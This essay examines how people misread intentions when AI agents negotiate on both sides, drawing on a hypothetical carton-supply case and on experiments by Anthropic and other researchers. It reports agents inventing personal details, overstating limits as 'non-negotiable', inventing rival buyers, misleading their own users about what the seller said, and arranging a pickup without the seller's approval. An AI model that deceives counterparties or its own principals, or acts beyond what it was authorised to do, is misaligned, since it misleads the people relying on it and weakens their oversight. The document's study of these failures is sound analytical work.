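# How intentions are misread when AI agents negotiate on both sides

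## Dealings in which each side sees only the other's AI agent

AI agents are software systems, most of them built on language models, that write messages, negotiate and close deals for the people and organisations that deploy them. Large retailers have used them to negotiate with suppliers for several years, and in 2026 Meta and OpenAI began offering personal agents to consumers. When both sides use an agent, the people on each side never meet, and each side has to infer what the other person, firm or government wants from what its agent writes. People have long had to make similar inferences when dealing through lawyers, brokers and ambassadors, but those go-betweens were human, and everyone has a lifetime of practice in reading other humans.

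In one hypothetical case, a small carton maker has sold boxes to the same food company for six years, most recently at 46 cents each. Both firms now leave reorders to their AI agents. At three one afternoon, the food company's agent sends the carton maker's agent a message: "41 cents, final offer. Accept by five o'clock or the order goes to someone else." The carton maker's agent isn't authorized to accept that price, so it forwards the message to the owner, who has two hours to work out what it means.

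The food company may want to squeeze a small supplier, or may have already picked a replacement. It may be in a hurry because a packing line runs out of boxes on Thursday. It may also have no particular attitude to the carton maker, and its agent may run on a model that writes this way to everyone. The message reads the same in each case, but the sensible reply differs. If the buyer is hostile, the owner should hold the price and start looking for other customers. If it is in a hurry, it would probably pay more for boxes by Wednesday. If the model is merely blunt, the word "final" carries no information, and the owner should ignore it and send back 45 cents.

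The food company and the carton maker are *principals*, the parties for whom the agents act. An *agent* is the AI system that exchanges the messages and makes or accepts the offers. The *counterparty* is the principal on the other side, which for the carton maker's owner is the food company. The *provider* is the company that trains or hosts the model on which an agent runs. It has no stake in the deal, but its training choices may account for the tone of the message. The *mandate* is what a principal has authorised its agent to seek, offer and accept. Suppose the food company's purchasing manager authorised anything up to 45 cents, with delivery within ten days, and typed nothing about tone or deadlines. In that case the offer was not final, and the model added the five o'clock deadline without instruction. The owner can see neither fact because the food company keeps its mandate private,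 since a supplier who knew the limit would ask for the full 45 cents.

*Misattribution* is crediting a principal with an intention it does not have, or missing one that it does. An owner who sees hostility that is absent may take offence at a stock phrase, refuse to quote, and lose a customer who would have paid 45. An owner who misses hostility that is present may dismiss the message as an artefact of the software, buy a new cutting machine in reliance on the account, and learn in spring that the food company meant what the message said. An owner who resolves never to take an agent's rudeness personally will stop quarrelling with well-meaning customers but will also stop noticing hostile ones. Only better evidence about the principal reduces both errors at once, and an agent in the middle removes much of the evidence that people ordinarily use.

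### What goes missing when principals never meet

If the purchasing manager had phoned with the same 41 cents, the owner would have had more clues to the manager's intentions. An embarrassed tone suggests that the number came from higher up, and a pause before the word "final" suggests that it could still change. After six years, the owner would also know whether this manager is always curt, in which case curtness means little, or has never been curt before. The manager might have mentioned, off the record, that the finance department was going through every contract that month. The owner could also have asked whether the manager meant it.

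An agent can write warmly, search six years of correspondence, and answer when the owner asks whether it meant what it wrote. But it can't give the owner an involuntary signal like the manager's pause, which is informative because it comes from the person who holds the intention and because most people have trouble faking one. When an agent follows a hard message with a softer one, both come from the same model under the same mandate. Unless the agent has consulted its principal in between, its answer to "did you mean that?" is no evidence of what the principal meant.

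Shared history can even mislead. *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, by 鲍, recounts an interview in which Vladimir Keil, who runs the procurement startup Lio, recalled that large companies used to ignore purchases under $50,000 because they had no staff to haggle over them. A $40,000 bill from a small supplier might well have gone unchallenged. Lio's agent now bargains over such bills automatically. A supplier whose invoices have gone unchallenged for years will be inclined to take the first demand for a discount as a change in the customer's attitude, when the customer has only gained the capacity to bargain over small bills.

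Suppliers may also read something into a buyer's decision to use a go-between at all. In an early report on Pactum, whose software bargains with vendors for Walmart, Fortune (2021) warned that some contractors might take offence at a large corporation leaving them to a chatbot, and that the software would sometimes miss a nuance. Vendors could no longer hope to improve a deal over dinner or a round of golf, though many had been too small to get much of an executive's attention anyway. In *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement*, Holland, the founder of the procurement-software company Keelvar, argues that suppliers do not miss slow processes, vague requirements or silence after a bid, and that their response rates have risen as automation has spread. Keelvar sells the automation, but the argument is reasonable for suppliers that never had a relationship with the buyer, and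 weaker for those that did, such as the carton maker.

### Where agents deal with agents in late 2026

Buyers in procurement have gone furthest in using AI negotiators. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use them to agree binding terms with suppliers. At Walmart, Pactum's agents handle payment terms and price discounts (Procurement Magazine, 2026). It is harder to establish whether suppliers also use agents. In earlier years, people clearly negotiated for the suppliers, since roughly 75% of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* (about 2023). *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes a move towards "human-to-machine" negotiation, with buyers using the first such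 tools for non-critical purchases.

Holland reports that suppliers on Keelvar's platform first used bidding agents of their own to respond to a buyer's agent in December 2025, in 74 sourcing events (an event is one round of seeking bids and awarding an order). By July 2026 the monthly figure was 1,420, about 8% of all events. These are a vendor's figures for its own platform, an event counts if even one supplier in it used an agent, and the July figure was nearly triple June's. The supplier agents only compute bids from pricing rules that the supplier encodes once, and revise those bids when automated feedback arrives, so the bids have little tone to misread. Holland finds the fastest growth where requests are frequent and urgent and prices follow a formula, as in spot freight, parcels and packaging reorders. The carton maker's order is the kind of business that is moving to agents, though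 on Keelvar it would be handled through structured bids rather than messages in prose.

Agents that bargain in prose respond to each other's manner. PYMNTS describes an experiment in which Jared Curhan, Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues ran over 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. Opposing agents routinely walked away from one whose instructions included "fairness or perception does not matter — only winning". Walking away made some sense because a person had written those instructions. The carton maker may get equally cold messages from an agent whose principal gave no such instructions.

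Personal agents for consumers are newer. Meta launched Muse in September 2026 to book, buy and negotiate for its users (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). OpenAI's Dots followed later that month. They browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user lets them access, and since 2 December they have come with a $20-a-month subscription (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Sellers have agents too. In June, Meta released an assistant worldwide that small firms can run on WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger (Hale, 2026, *Meta's AI Business Agent is a small and medium businesses guru*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, now wants a network connecting Muse users with businesses (Sunny K S, 2026, *Meta's Muse AI*). If people and businesses adopt it, one provider could supply the agents on both sides of a sale.

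Negotiation between consumers' AI agents is still mostly a future possibility. In *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, Loupia (2026) writes that two agents may soon settle the price of a second-hand bicycle. Loupia adds that Anthropic is consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side, before it sends its own agents into such negotiations. Agents had already traded on behalf of Anthropic's own employees in Project Deal, a company experiment.

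An AI agent on just one side is enough to cause a misunderstanding. In late September, a Toronto man, Matt Robb, was selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace with a standing setting that let Muse, Meta's AI agent, answer messages. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), which draws on a Guardian report, Muse arranged a pickup at Robb's building without his knowledge and gave the impression that he was home when he was out. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard. Robb had expected Muse to ask for another approval before any visit. The buyer, who was not using an agent as far as anyone has reported, had good reason to think that Robb had invited them over and then not bothered to come down.

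The clearest case of two firms' agents striking a deal is a cross-border sale that Sber, Russia's largest bank, announced in November 2026. Sber said the fertiliser company PhosAgro had bought 100 tonnes of an ore-processing reagent from an Indian supplier through the two firms' agents, for more than 30 million rupees (about $320,000). Chugueva (2026), in *Experts unlock next AI frontiers, from agentic trade to robot ballet*, names the supplier as Pharcos. PhosAgro's agent ran on Sber's GigaNetwork platform, and an Indian AI company had developed the supplier's. According to ПРАЙМ's *ИИ-агенты из России и Индии провели трансграничную сделку на платформе "Сбера"* (2026), a Russian news agency's account of the bank's press release, the buyer's agent asks the supplier's for a commercial proposal, and the two agree on price, quantity and other delivery terms. Each agent is verified and acts within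 the authority its company gave it. Bank identification and a digital signature then let each side confirm who is negotiating and for whom, but not what the other side wants. Chugueva writes that the agents negotiated and executed the deal autonomously, though neither report makes clear whether someone at each firm had to approve the final terms.

Diplomats also use AI, but to prepare for negotiations. In ПРАЙМ's *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026), the Russian presidential envoy Kirill Dmitriev describes loading data into a model, asking what an agreement might look like, and then asking how to make it better reflect the Russian position. He adds that people must always check the result. Qatar's foreign ministry has a multilingual platform that follows breaking news and social media for its diplomats, according to Gulf Times' *Qatar introduces AI-powered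 news radar for diplomats* (2026). In RT's *Кандидат на пост Генсека ООН заявила, что ИИ не заменит дипломатов* (2026), a candidate for UN Secretary-General says AI has a role in translation and analysis but cannot fully replace human contact in negotiations. The AI Negotiation Forum, an online meeting of negotiators, mediators and diplomats planned for January 2027, also treats AI as part of practitioners' workflow. No publicly known negotiation between states has been run by agents from start to finish. Governments have reasons to keep such negotiations secret, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence that none have happened than it would be in commerce. The public examples of AI systems confronting each other as states are experiments, such as simulated nuclear crises.

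### Agents that advise and agents that commit

Dmitriev's model advises a negotiator, while PhosAgro's agent deals with the other side directly. A negotiator who takes advice from a model still does the talking, so the other side can see them hesitate, ask what a phrase meant, and get an answer from someone who knows. Bad advice may lead to a bad position, but a person has still adopted it. The full problem arises only when an agent speaks and commits alone, because then nobody who holds the intention takes part in the exchange.

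Firms tend to move gradually from the first arrangement towards the second. At Lio, 鲍 reports, the agent at first only proposes a move in each round, and a person confirms it. As trust grows, customers let it negotiate alone over thousands of dollars, then tens of thousands and eventually hundreds of thousands. For supply contracts worth hundreds of millions, people stay in charge and the agent prompts them. For example, if the other side wants 10% more because oil has risen 10%, the agent points out that oil-based materials make up only 30% of the part. Holland also reports that people still run the largest and most strategic negotiations on Keelvar, about 1,700 events a month, and recommends spending thresholds above which a person must approve an award.

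Requiring approval brings a person back into the process, but not always at the point where a misreading starts. American subscribers can approve their Dots' purchases through ChatGPT Wallet (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). In one example in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent starts a refund request for an overpriced television only after the user agrees. Companies using GigaCowork, Sber's agent-building platform, decide which actions need a person's consent, according to a report by the regional news agency Псковское агентство информации, *Сбер научил ИИ-агентов договариваться и заключать сделки* (2026). But a person who consents to a purchase or a refund has not necessarily approved the wording of the emails that led to it, and a manager who approves an agent's draft without reading it has authorized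 the message without forming any intention about what it says. A court might still hold the food company to its agent's offer, but legal responsibility for a message does not show that anyone meant it. The counterparty also cannot see how much approval there was. The carton maker's owner, with two hours to answer, does not know whether the purchasing manager chose the words "final offer", glanced at them, or has not yet heard of them.

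## How a principal's wishes change on the way to the other side

In the carton case, the purchasing manager wanted boxes at a decent price from a supplier worth keeping, but the owner received "41 cents, final offer." In between, the manager typed instructions, the company that set up the agent added its own, and a model interpreted both and wrote a message. Any of these steps can lose something the manager cares about or add something the manager never intended.

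An agent's *default behaviour* is what its model does in a negotiation regardless of what the principal wants, because of how the provider trained it or how somebody set it up. Its *fidelity* is how much its behaviour depends on the principal's wishes rather than on those defaults. When fidelity is low, the counterparty learns mostly about the model. An agent can have high fidelity in one respect and none in another. For example, the food company's agent might write "final offer" to every supplier by default but still follow the manager's price limit closely.

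### What people leave out of their instructions

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, ran in December 2025, in which AI agents traded for 69 of its San Francisco employees. Claude interviewed each employee for under ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Anthropic used the answers to write standing instructions for each person's agent. For a week the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the office messaging system, with $100 to spend per person. They could not go back to their principals with questions. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items, and the staff then met to exchange the goods.

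Claude bought one participant a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had matched his taste exactly, which Anthropic found uncanny, but it didn't act on the fact that he already had one. To the seller, the purchase must have looked like strong evidence that he wanted a snowboard.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel published in September, measured how well agents picked up their principals' preferences. Employees at six offices each brought in a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books themselves, so that Anthropic could compare each agent's ranking with its principal's. The two agreed on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and perhaps it is, but guessing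 would get about half the pairs right. The agents traded well, and Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to what they didn't know about the people they were trading for.

A price limit is easier to put into words than taste in books, but it can mislead too. A party's *reservation price* is the worst price it would accept rather than walk away. Suppose the purchasing manager typed 45 cents as the limit because that was the figure in the budget. If the packing line is about to run out of boxes, the food company might pay 50 rather than have none, but the manager never mentioned this because nobody asked. The agent will then turn down a deal at 46 that its principal would have welcomed, and the carton maker will conclude that the food company didn't much want the boxes.

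Some people are better than others at telling an agent what they want. Imas, Lee and Misra (2026), in *Agentic Interactions*, had people write instructions for buying and selling agents, let the agents negotiate, and compared the results with negotiations between humans in the same setting. They found significant variation in what they call "machine fluency", the ability to get an agent to pursue one's actual objective, and people's individual characteristics predicted it. Gender and personality explained a substantial part of the outcomes, even though the agents had no information about either. So people's traits affect the prompts they write without their intending it. Some of these patterns ran in the opposite direction from those in human bargaining, so a trait that makes someone a tough negotiator in person might make their agent easier to bargain with. A counterparty would therefore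 have a hard time using these patterns.

The gap between wish and instruction can also be deliberate. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied 9,840 negotiations between agents over supply contracts. They distinguished two kinds of patience that bargaining theory usually treats as one: economic patience, which reflects how much the principal actually loses by waiting, and strategic patience, which is how patient the prompt makes the agent. A human negotiator who pretends to be in no hurry has to keep up the act, but a firm can just write the pretence into a prompt. The patience setting accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment's design produced in how the two sides divided the gains. That figure isn't an estimate for real markets, because the researchers chose how widely to vary patience and each agent knew the other's setting. But if a supplier finds the food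 company's agent unhurried, it has learned about the agent's setting, and the company's packing line may still be about to stop on Thursday.

### What the operator and the model add

Between the principal and the model there is often an *operator*, the company that builds the agent as a product and writes its standing instructions. For the food company, this might be a procurement-software firm. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) wrote such instructions for agents buying cars, electronics and property. Apart from the product details and budget, every buying agent got the same prompt, with instructions to get the lowest price, be natural and conversational, be concise, and not reveal the budget unless necessary. A seller who liked a buyer's friendly, concise manner would have been responding to the researchers' instructions.

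An operator also decides how the agents negotiate, and this can change the price. Liang and Xu kept each side's payoffs the same but limited the agents to exchanging numerical offers, without conversation. The buyer's share of the gains rose from 41.9% to 51.3% with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on both sides, but the same change favoured sellers with Google's two more capable Gemini models.

The model then has to interpret what it receives, and older models did this badly. Zhu and colleagues gave their buying agents budgets ranging from 80% of a product's wholesale cost to 120% of its retail price. Every agent was told to get the lowest price it could, so a larger budget shouldn't have changed how hard it bargained. But agents with high budgets gave in sooner, and agents with lower budgets won significantly bigger discounts on the same products. The agents seem to have treated the budget as something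 closer to a target than a limit. Some went over budget and bought products their users couldn't afford, and some selling agents sold below cost.

Those agents ran on models from 2025 and earlier, such as o3 and GPT-3.5. The crudest errors have since become rare in good models. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6%, and the flagships in none. A ruinous offer from a cheap model may still be a mistake.

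Good models haven't converged on one way of bargaining, however. Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, using prompts that followed a common pattern, on a problem in which a buyer who knows something about demand has to agree on a quantity and a payment with a seller who doesn't. When the same model played both sides, the buyer got an average of 40% of the joint gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Models from the same provider also differed, with the buyer's share ranging from 53% to 91% across the Qwen models. But the order of the three providers stayed the same when the researchers removed conversation, and again when they removed the cost of delay.

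The differences persisted when flagship models from different providers negotiated with each other. Gemini took 67% of the gain as a buyer and kept 48% as a seller. The Qwen flagship, though highly capable, kept only 27% as a seller. A buyer who did that well against a supplier's agent might decide that the supplier was desperate for the order and push harder next time, when the real cause might be that the supplier's agent makes concessions whenever it sells.

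### Invented facts and hardened positions

Agents sometimes tell the other side things that have no basis in their instructions. In Project Deal, one employee's agent offered a free day out with her dog, and another employee's agent was interested. In the long exchange that followed, one of the agents wrote that it was finally following up because "life got busy with moving into my new place", and mentioned a chair there that started conversations. The agent had invented these details. Anthropic suspects that Claude had slipped into playing a person chatting online and lost track of its role as an agent acting for one.

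The invented house move did no harm, and the two people and the dog had their day out. A similar invention could easily do harm in business. A supplier who is falsely told that a customer has been busy moving premises will have an innocent explanation for a month of silence, and might deliver to the wrong address. Making up a house move is an *off-mandate act*, something an agent does that its principal neither authorised nor intended. The recipient can't detect it from the message, because a person could have written exactly the same thing.

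But a message that sounds invented may be true. Another agent in the same market offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, explaining that its human had said it could buy itself a small present. Its principal, an employee called Mikaela, had in fact told it to. A sensible reader would probably have believed the message about the house move but doubted this one.

Rowan asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent did as asked. While trying to buy a folding bicycle, it announced a budget of up to $100, then wiped away a tear and pleaded that it was a humble cowpoke without much to its name. The hardship was part of the character, so a seller who took pity on Rowan, or assumed Rowan had no money, would have been taking a joke seriously.

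Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, measured how often agents misstate things to the other side. The rate depended on whether the agent had a user to talk to, which a counterparty can't see. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models in seven games, including a bicycle sale, a service contract and the division of camping supplies. In one arrangement, both agents had their principals' preferences in their prompts. In the other, one of the agents had a user, played by another model, whom it could consult in private and who had to consent to the final deal. The preferences were the same in both arrangements.

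Agents with a user got results that were 13.7% better on average, and they bargained harder. They conceded in smaller steps and made five offers on average, compared with about three for agents without a user. They also passed off a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17.4% of negotiations, compared with 2.9% for those without one. One user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and warned the agent against making up a tougher limit, but the agent told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable". Overstating limits this way had almost no correlation with the payout (0.08), so it misled the other side without helping the user much.

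Statements with no basis at all were rarer. Agents with a user made at least one false or unsupported statement to the other side, or brought in terms outside the deal, in 5.5% of negotiations, against 2.6% without a user. Most of these were mistakes about where the bargaining stood. One agent credited its opponent with a $1,000 concession when the offer had gone from $10,800 to $11,000. Agents invented pressure, such as a threat to turn to other buyers in a game that had none, in 0.9% of negotiations with a user and 0.2% without. If these rates carried over to procurement, the carton maker's owner would have more reason to doubt a claim that an offer is final than a claim that a rival supplier exists. The rates varied widely by model. With a user, Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved towards the other side in 12.9% of negotiations and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in 0.4%.

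Agents also misled their own users in 14.3% of negotiations, though the rate again varied widely between models, with 50% for Haiku 4.5 and 1.6% for Terra. One agent pressed its user to accept a price by claiming that the seller refused to go lower, which the seller had never said. So when a counterparty receives an angry or resigned reply, the user who authorised it may have been reacting to an offer or refusal that nobody made.

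Some of this misbehaviour appeared even when the user contributed nothing. When Pan and colleagues had the user answer every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", the improvement in payouts vanished, but agents still misled their users in 8.6% of negotiations and misbehaved towards the other side in 3.7%. Nobody yet knows why. The main comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of having a user, because an agent with a user has to ask for the preferences, while an agent without one has them in its prompt. Real people might affect agents differently from simulated ones, and another model identified the misbehaviour in the transcripts. Even so, the result is awkward for firms that rely on human approval. Giving the purchasing manager a say in the negotiation may get the food company a better price but also make its agent's messages a less reliable guide to what the manager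 wants.

### Whether the person or the model decides the outcome

Anthropic ran four versions of the Project Deal market at once, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two of them, including the one whose deals were carried out, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The participants didn't know this. For the same item, an Opus agent earned $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price in these markets was $12 and the mean was about $20. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users.

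Some individual differences were much larger. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $35 when Haiku was. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 or $38 between the same two people. Anthropic sells the stronger model, so it has an interest in this result, but it assigned the models at random. The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice. On a seven-point scale where the midpoint was fairest, participants rated Opus agents' deals 4.05 on average and Haiku agents' deals 4.06.

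Telling an agent to be aggressive had much less effect. Claude read the interviews and identified the participants who had asked for this, such as one who wanted his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Their agents were not significantly more likely to sell an item, and they didn't pay less when buying. Their items sold for roughly $6 more, but these participants had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1, which could easily be chance. The result was the same in Project Swap, where Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected how well an agent negotiated more than the instructions did.

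Imas, Lee and Misra found nearly the opposite. In their marketplace, who had written an agent's instructions mattered as much as the information or code that agents shared, and often more. The outcomes were at least as spread out as when humans bargained with each other. Anthropic acknowledges that its own result is somewhat in tension with this. The disagreement matters to anyone facing an unusually hard bargain, because it bears on whether the bargain reflects the other person or the software they use.

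The findings conflict partly because the experiments varied different things. As Liang and Xu point out, Imas, Lee and Misra kept the model fixed and varied the people. Their experiment therefore could not show differences between models. Project Deal used two models of very different strength, and its participants were colleagues selling things they no longer wanted. One told Claude that he wanted "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler".

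A small calculation shows how much this can matter. One way to put a number on fidelity is as a share of variation:

F = Var(E[B | W]) / Var(B)

Here B is the behaviour, such as the final price, and W is what the principal wants. E[B | W] is the average behaviour of all the agents whose principals want the same thing, and Var is the variance, a measure of spread. F is 1 if wishes fully determine the behaviour, and 0 if agents behave the same on average whatever their principals want. Suppose half the sellers in a market are eager to sell, which lowers their prices by $5, and half are reluctant, which raises them by $5. Half of each group have a weak model, which lowers prices by $1.50, and half have a strong one, which raises them by $1.50. Nothing else affects prices. The two variances are 25 and 2.25, so F is 25/27.25, or 92%. If the same two models serve sellers who all want nearly the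 same thing, so that wishes move prices by only 50 cents either way, F falls to 0.25/2.5, or 10%, although the agents respond to their principals exactly as before. Accurate experiments could therefore produce either figure, depending on how much the sellers' wishes vary.

Project Deal was also a better test of models than of instructions. Many participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, so Anthropic could compare the same person selling the same things. Each participant gave only one set of instructions, so Anthropic had to compare people who gave aggressive instructions with other people selling other goods, which is a far noisier comparison. Anthropic estimated that an Opus agent raised the chance of selling an item by 6.6 percentage points and that aggressive instructions raised it by 5.2. Neither estimate was statistically significant, though the one for Opus came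 close, so they don't justify saying that the model matters and the instructions don't. Project Swap is more persuasive because Anthropic varied both. But Anthropic supplied the instructions itself, so the experiment can't show how much instructions written by different people would vary.

The content of the instructions probably explains much of the rest. "Be aggressive" describes a manner, whereas an asking price is something a model can act on directly. In Project Deal, people who asked for more did get more, although they may also have had better things to sell. Adjusting for asking prices is the right way to isolate the effect of manner, but it also removes one of the main ways a person's wishes could affect the price. In the marketplace that Imas, Lee and Misra studied, people wrote their own instructions, so they could differ in anything they thought to include. Liang and Xu note that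 prompting strategy was also a central influence in the competition in which 286 people wrote prompts and agents held more than 180,000 negotiations. The length of the instructions seems less important, since a patience setting can be a single number and it changed the division of gains more than anything else in Liang and Xu's design.

The studies also measured different things. Anthropic compared the average result of aggressive principals with that of everyone else, while Imas, Lee and Misra looked at how much results varied depending on who wrote the prompt. For example, two people might each ask for a tough agent to sell a lamp. One agent holds out skilfully and gets $30, while the other annoys its only serious buyer and gets $10. Two other people ask for a polite agent and get $20 each. Both pairs average $20, so toughness made no difference on average, even though the tough agents'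 results differed by $20 depending on who wrote the prompt.

Low stakes explain less than they seem to. Liang and Xu's prompts had a very large effect even though their agents were bargaining over imaginary contracts with nothing at stake. Still, people may well take less trouble over instructions for selling a plush toy than for selling a car, and Anthropic says it didn't try to make its market especially competitive.

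Models may also differ in how much they respond to their principals. Anthropic tested only Claude models in Project Deal, and even these may differ. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, having a user to consult raised Claude Haiku 4.5's payouts by 19%, the most of any of the eight models, and Claude Sonnet 5's by a statistically insignificant 1.7%. A finding about how much instructions matter for one model may therefore not apply to its successor.

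The two sets of results conflict less than they first appear to. The concrete details a person gives an agent, such as prices and priorities, affect the deal, but a general request for toughness mostly doesn't, at least in the one market where this was tested with real goods. The model also shifts the outcome in a direction that the principal didn't choose and often can't detect.

### What a price can reveal, and what a tone can

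An observer can therefore infer something about a principal from an agent's price, but with a wide margin of error. In Project Deal, the choice of model changed the price by about a fifth of the median sale price. A buyer who saw the ruby sell for $35 might have guessed that its owner was eager to get rid of it, but the same owner's other agent sold it for $65.

Suppose the carton maker would go as low as 37 cents a box and the food company as high as 45, leaving 8 cents to divide. If the buyer's shares that Liang and Xu measured applied here, the two firms would settle at 41.8 cents with OpenAI's models on both sides and at 39.4 with Qwen's. On a large order, that 2.4-cent gap would look to either owner like a real difference in how hard the other side had pushed, even though neither firm's wishes had changed. This is only an illustration, because Liang and Xu's contracts were more complicated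 than a single price.

A price is better evidence of what a principal will accept than of how the principal feels. Now that the better models rarely agree to terms that lose money, an agent's acceptance of 44 cents is decent evidence that its mandate allows that price, but much weaker evidence of whether 44 cents is the limit. An observer can learn more from several offers in a row, particularly if they know which model is making them and how that model usually concedes.

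Tone is a much poorer guide to what a principal wants. An agent can follow its principal's instructions about tone exactly, as Rowan's cowboy did, and still give a false picture of the principal. Tone can also come from an operator's prompt or the model's habits, and the reader can't tell which from the message alone. Neither Anthropic in Project Deal nor Pan and colleagues asked anyone to guess a principal's wishes from an agent's wording, so their experiments don't measure how often such a guess would be right. The rate at which agents turned soft preferences into hard limits suggests that claims of firmness deserve particular suspicion. For the carton maker's owner, the number 41 is reasonable evidence that the food company will pay at least 41 cents, but "final" is much weaker evidence that it won't pay more.

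## How a counterparty infers what the principal wants

The carton maker's owner has to decide how much the words "final offer" reveal about the food company, given that a model may have chosen them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, gives an answer. To keep things simple, suppose the food company is either hostile, meaning that it wants to squeeze or replace the carton maker, or cooperative. The rule is easiest to use with odds, in which a 20% chance of hostility is 1 to 4:

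P(H | m) / P(C | m) = [P(H) / P(C)] × [P(m | H) / P(m | C)]

H means that the principal is hostile, C means that it is cooperative, and m is the message. P(H) and P(C) are the owner's probabilities before reading the message, and P(H | m) and P(C | m) are the probabilities afterwards. P(m | H) is the probability that a hostile principal's agent would send this message, and P(m | C) is the same probability for a cooperative principal's agent. If P(m | H) and P(m | C) are equal, the last fraction is 1 and the owner learns nothing from the message. If P(m | H) is eight times P(m | C), the odds of hostility rise eightfold.

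An agent complicates the last fraction, because some of its messages reflect the principal and others reflect the model's default behaviour. Each probability is therefore a mixture:

P(m | T) = f × p(m | T) + (1 − f) × d(m)

T is the type of principal, either H or C. Lowercase p(m | T) is the probability that a principal of that type would send m through a perfectly faithful agent. The default, d(m), is the probability that the model would send m on its own, whoever it worked for. The fidelity, f, is the probability that the message reflects the principal and not the default. It describes a single message, so it differs from F, the share of variation used earlier, although both are 0 when the principal's wishes make no difference.

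Suppose a hostile principal would send a blunt ultimatum 80% of the time and a cooperative principal would send one 10% of the time. An owner who initially puts the probability that the food company is hostile at 20%, and takes every word as the company's own (f = 1), multiplies odds of 1 to 4 by 8 and gets 2 to 1, or 67%. But if f is only 0.3 and the model sends ultimatums half the time by default (d = 0.5), the probability of an ultimatum is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59 from a hostile company and 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.38 from a cooperative one. The ratio falls from 8 to about 1.55, and the owner should put the probability of hostility at 28%. Even if every hostile principal would send an ultimatum and no cooperative one ever would, an ultimatum from this agent could only raise the probability to 32%.

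The trusting owner makes the opposite mistake after a courteous message. Hostile principals would send one 20% of the time and cooperative ones 90%, so an owner who assumes perfect fidelity puts the chance of hostility at 5%, when it should be 14%. Taking an agent's words at face value therefore causes both kinds of misattribution, with too much suspicion after a rude message and too little after a polite one.

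These numbers and the calculations with f and d below are illustrative. A real agent would probably have a higher f for its prices than for its tone.

### What repetition adds

An owner who dismisses one ultimatum may find five hard to ignore. If the five were independent and fully faithful, each would multiply the odds of hostility by 8, and together they would make it nearly certain. But they all come from the same model, and whatever habit produced one probably produced the rest.

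Suppose the model's default is fixed as either always blunt or always courteous, with equal probability, and the agent follows either its principal or its default throughout, with a 30% chance that it follows the principal. The probability of five blunt messages is then 0.3 × 0.8⁵ + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.448 for a hostile principal and 0.3 × 0.1⁵ + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.350 for a cooperative one. The probability that the principal is hostile is about 24%, which is lower than after a single message, because an agent following a hostile principal would send five blunt messages in a row only about a third of the time, whereas an always-blunt model would do so every time. The probability that the bluntness comes from the model's default rises from 83% after one message to 95% after five.

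The answer depends heavily on what the owner assumes about the agent:

| Assumption about five blunt messages | Chance that the principal is hostile |
|---|---|
| Each is independent and reflects the principal | over 99.9% |
| Each has a 30% chance of reflecting the principal, and the default varies from message to message | 69% |
| Each has a 30% chance of reflecting the principal, and the default is fixed | 47% |
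| The agent follows either its principal or a fixed default throughout | 24% |

Variation in tone can be more informative than repetition. Under the assumption in the bottom row, replacing one of the five blunt messages with a courteous one would raise the chance of hostility from 24% to over 99%, because a mix of tones rules out a fixed default and the other four ultimatums then count in full as evidence. Real models are less uniform than that, so the effect would be weaker. If all five messages are courteous, the chance of hostility stays at 14%, the same as after one.

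### What would distinguish the principal from the agent

A counterparty learns most about the principal from a message the model would rarely send by default, because d(m) then adds little to either probability. Costly concessions are good candidates. Suppose the food company's agent offers to pay in advance. 30% of cooperative principals and 3% of hostile ones would do this, and the model would do it by default 2% of the time. Even with f at 0.3, the offer lowers the probability that the principal is hostile from 20% to 5%.

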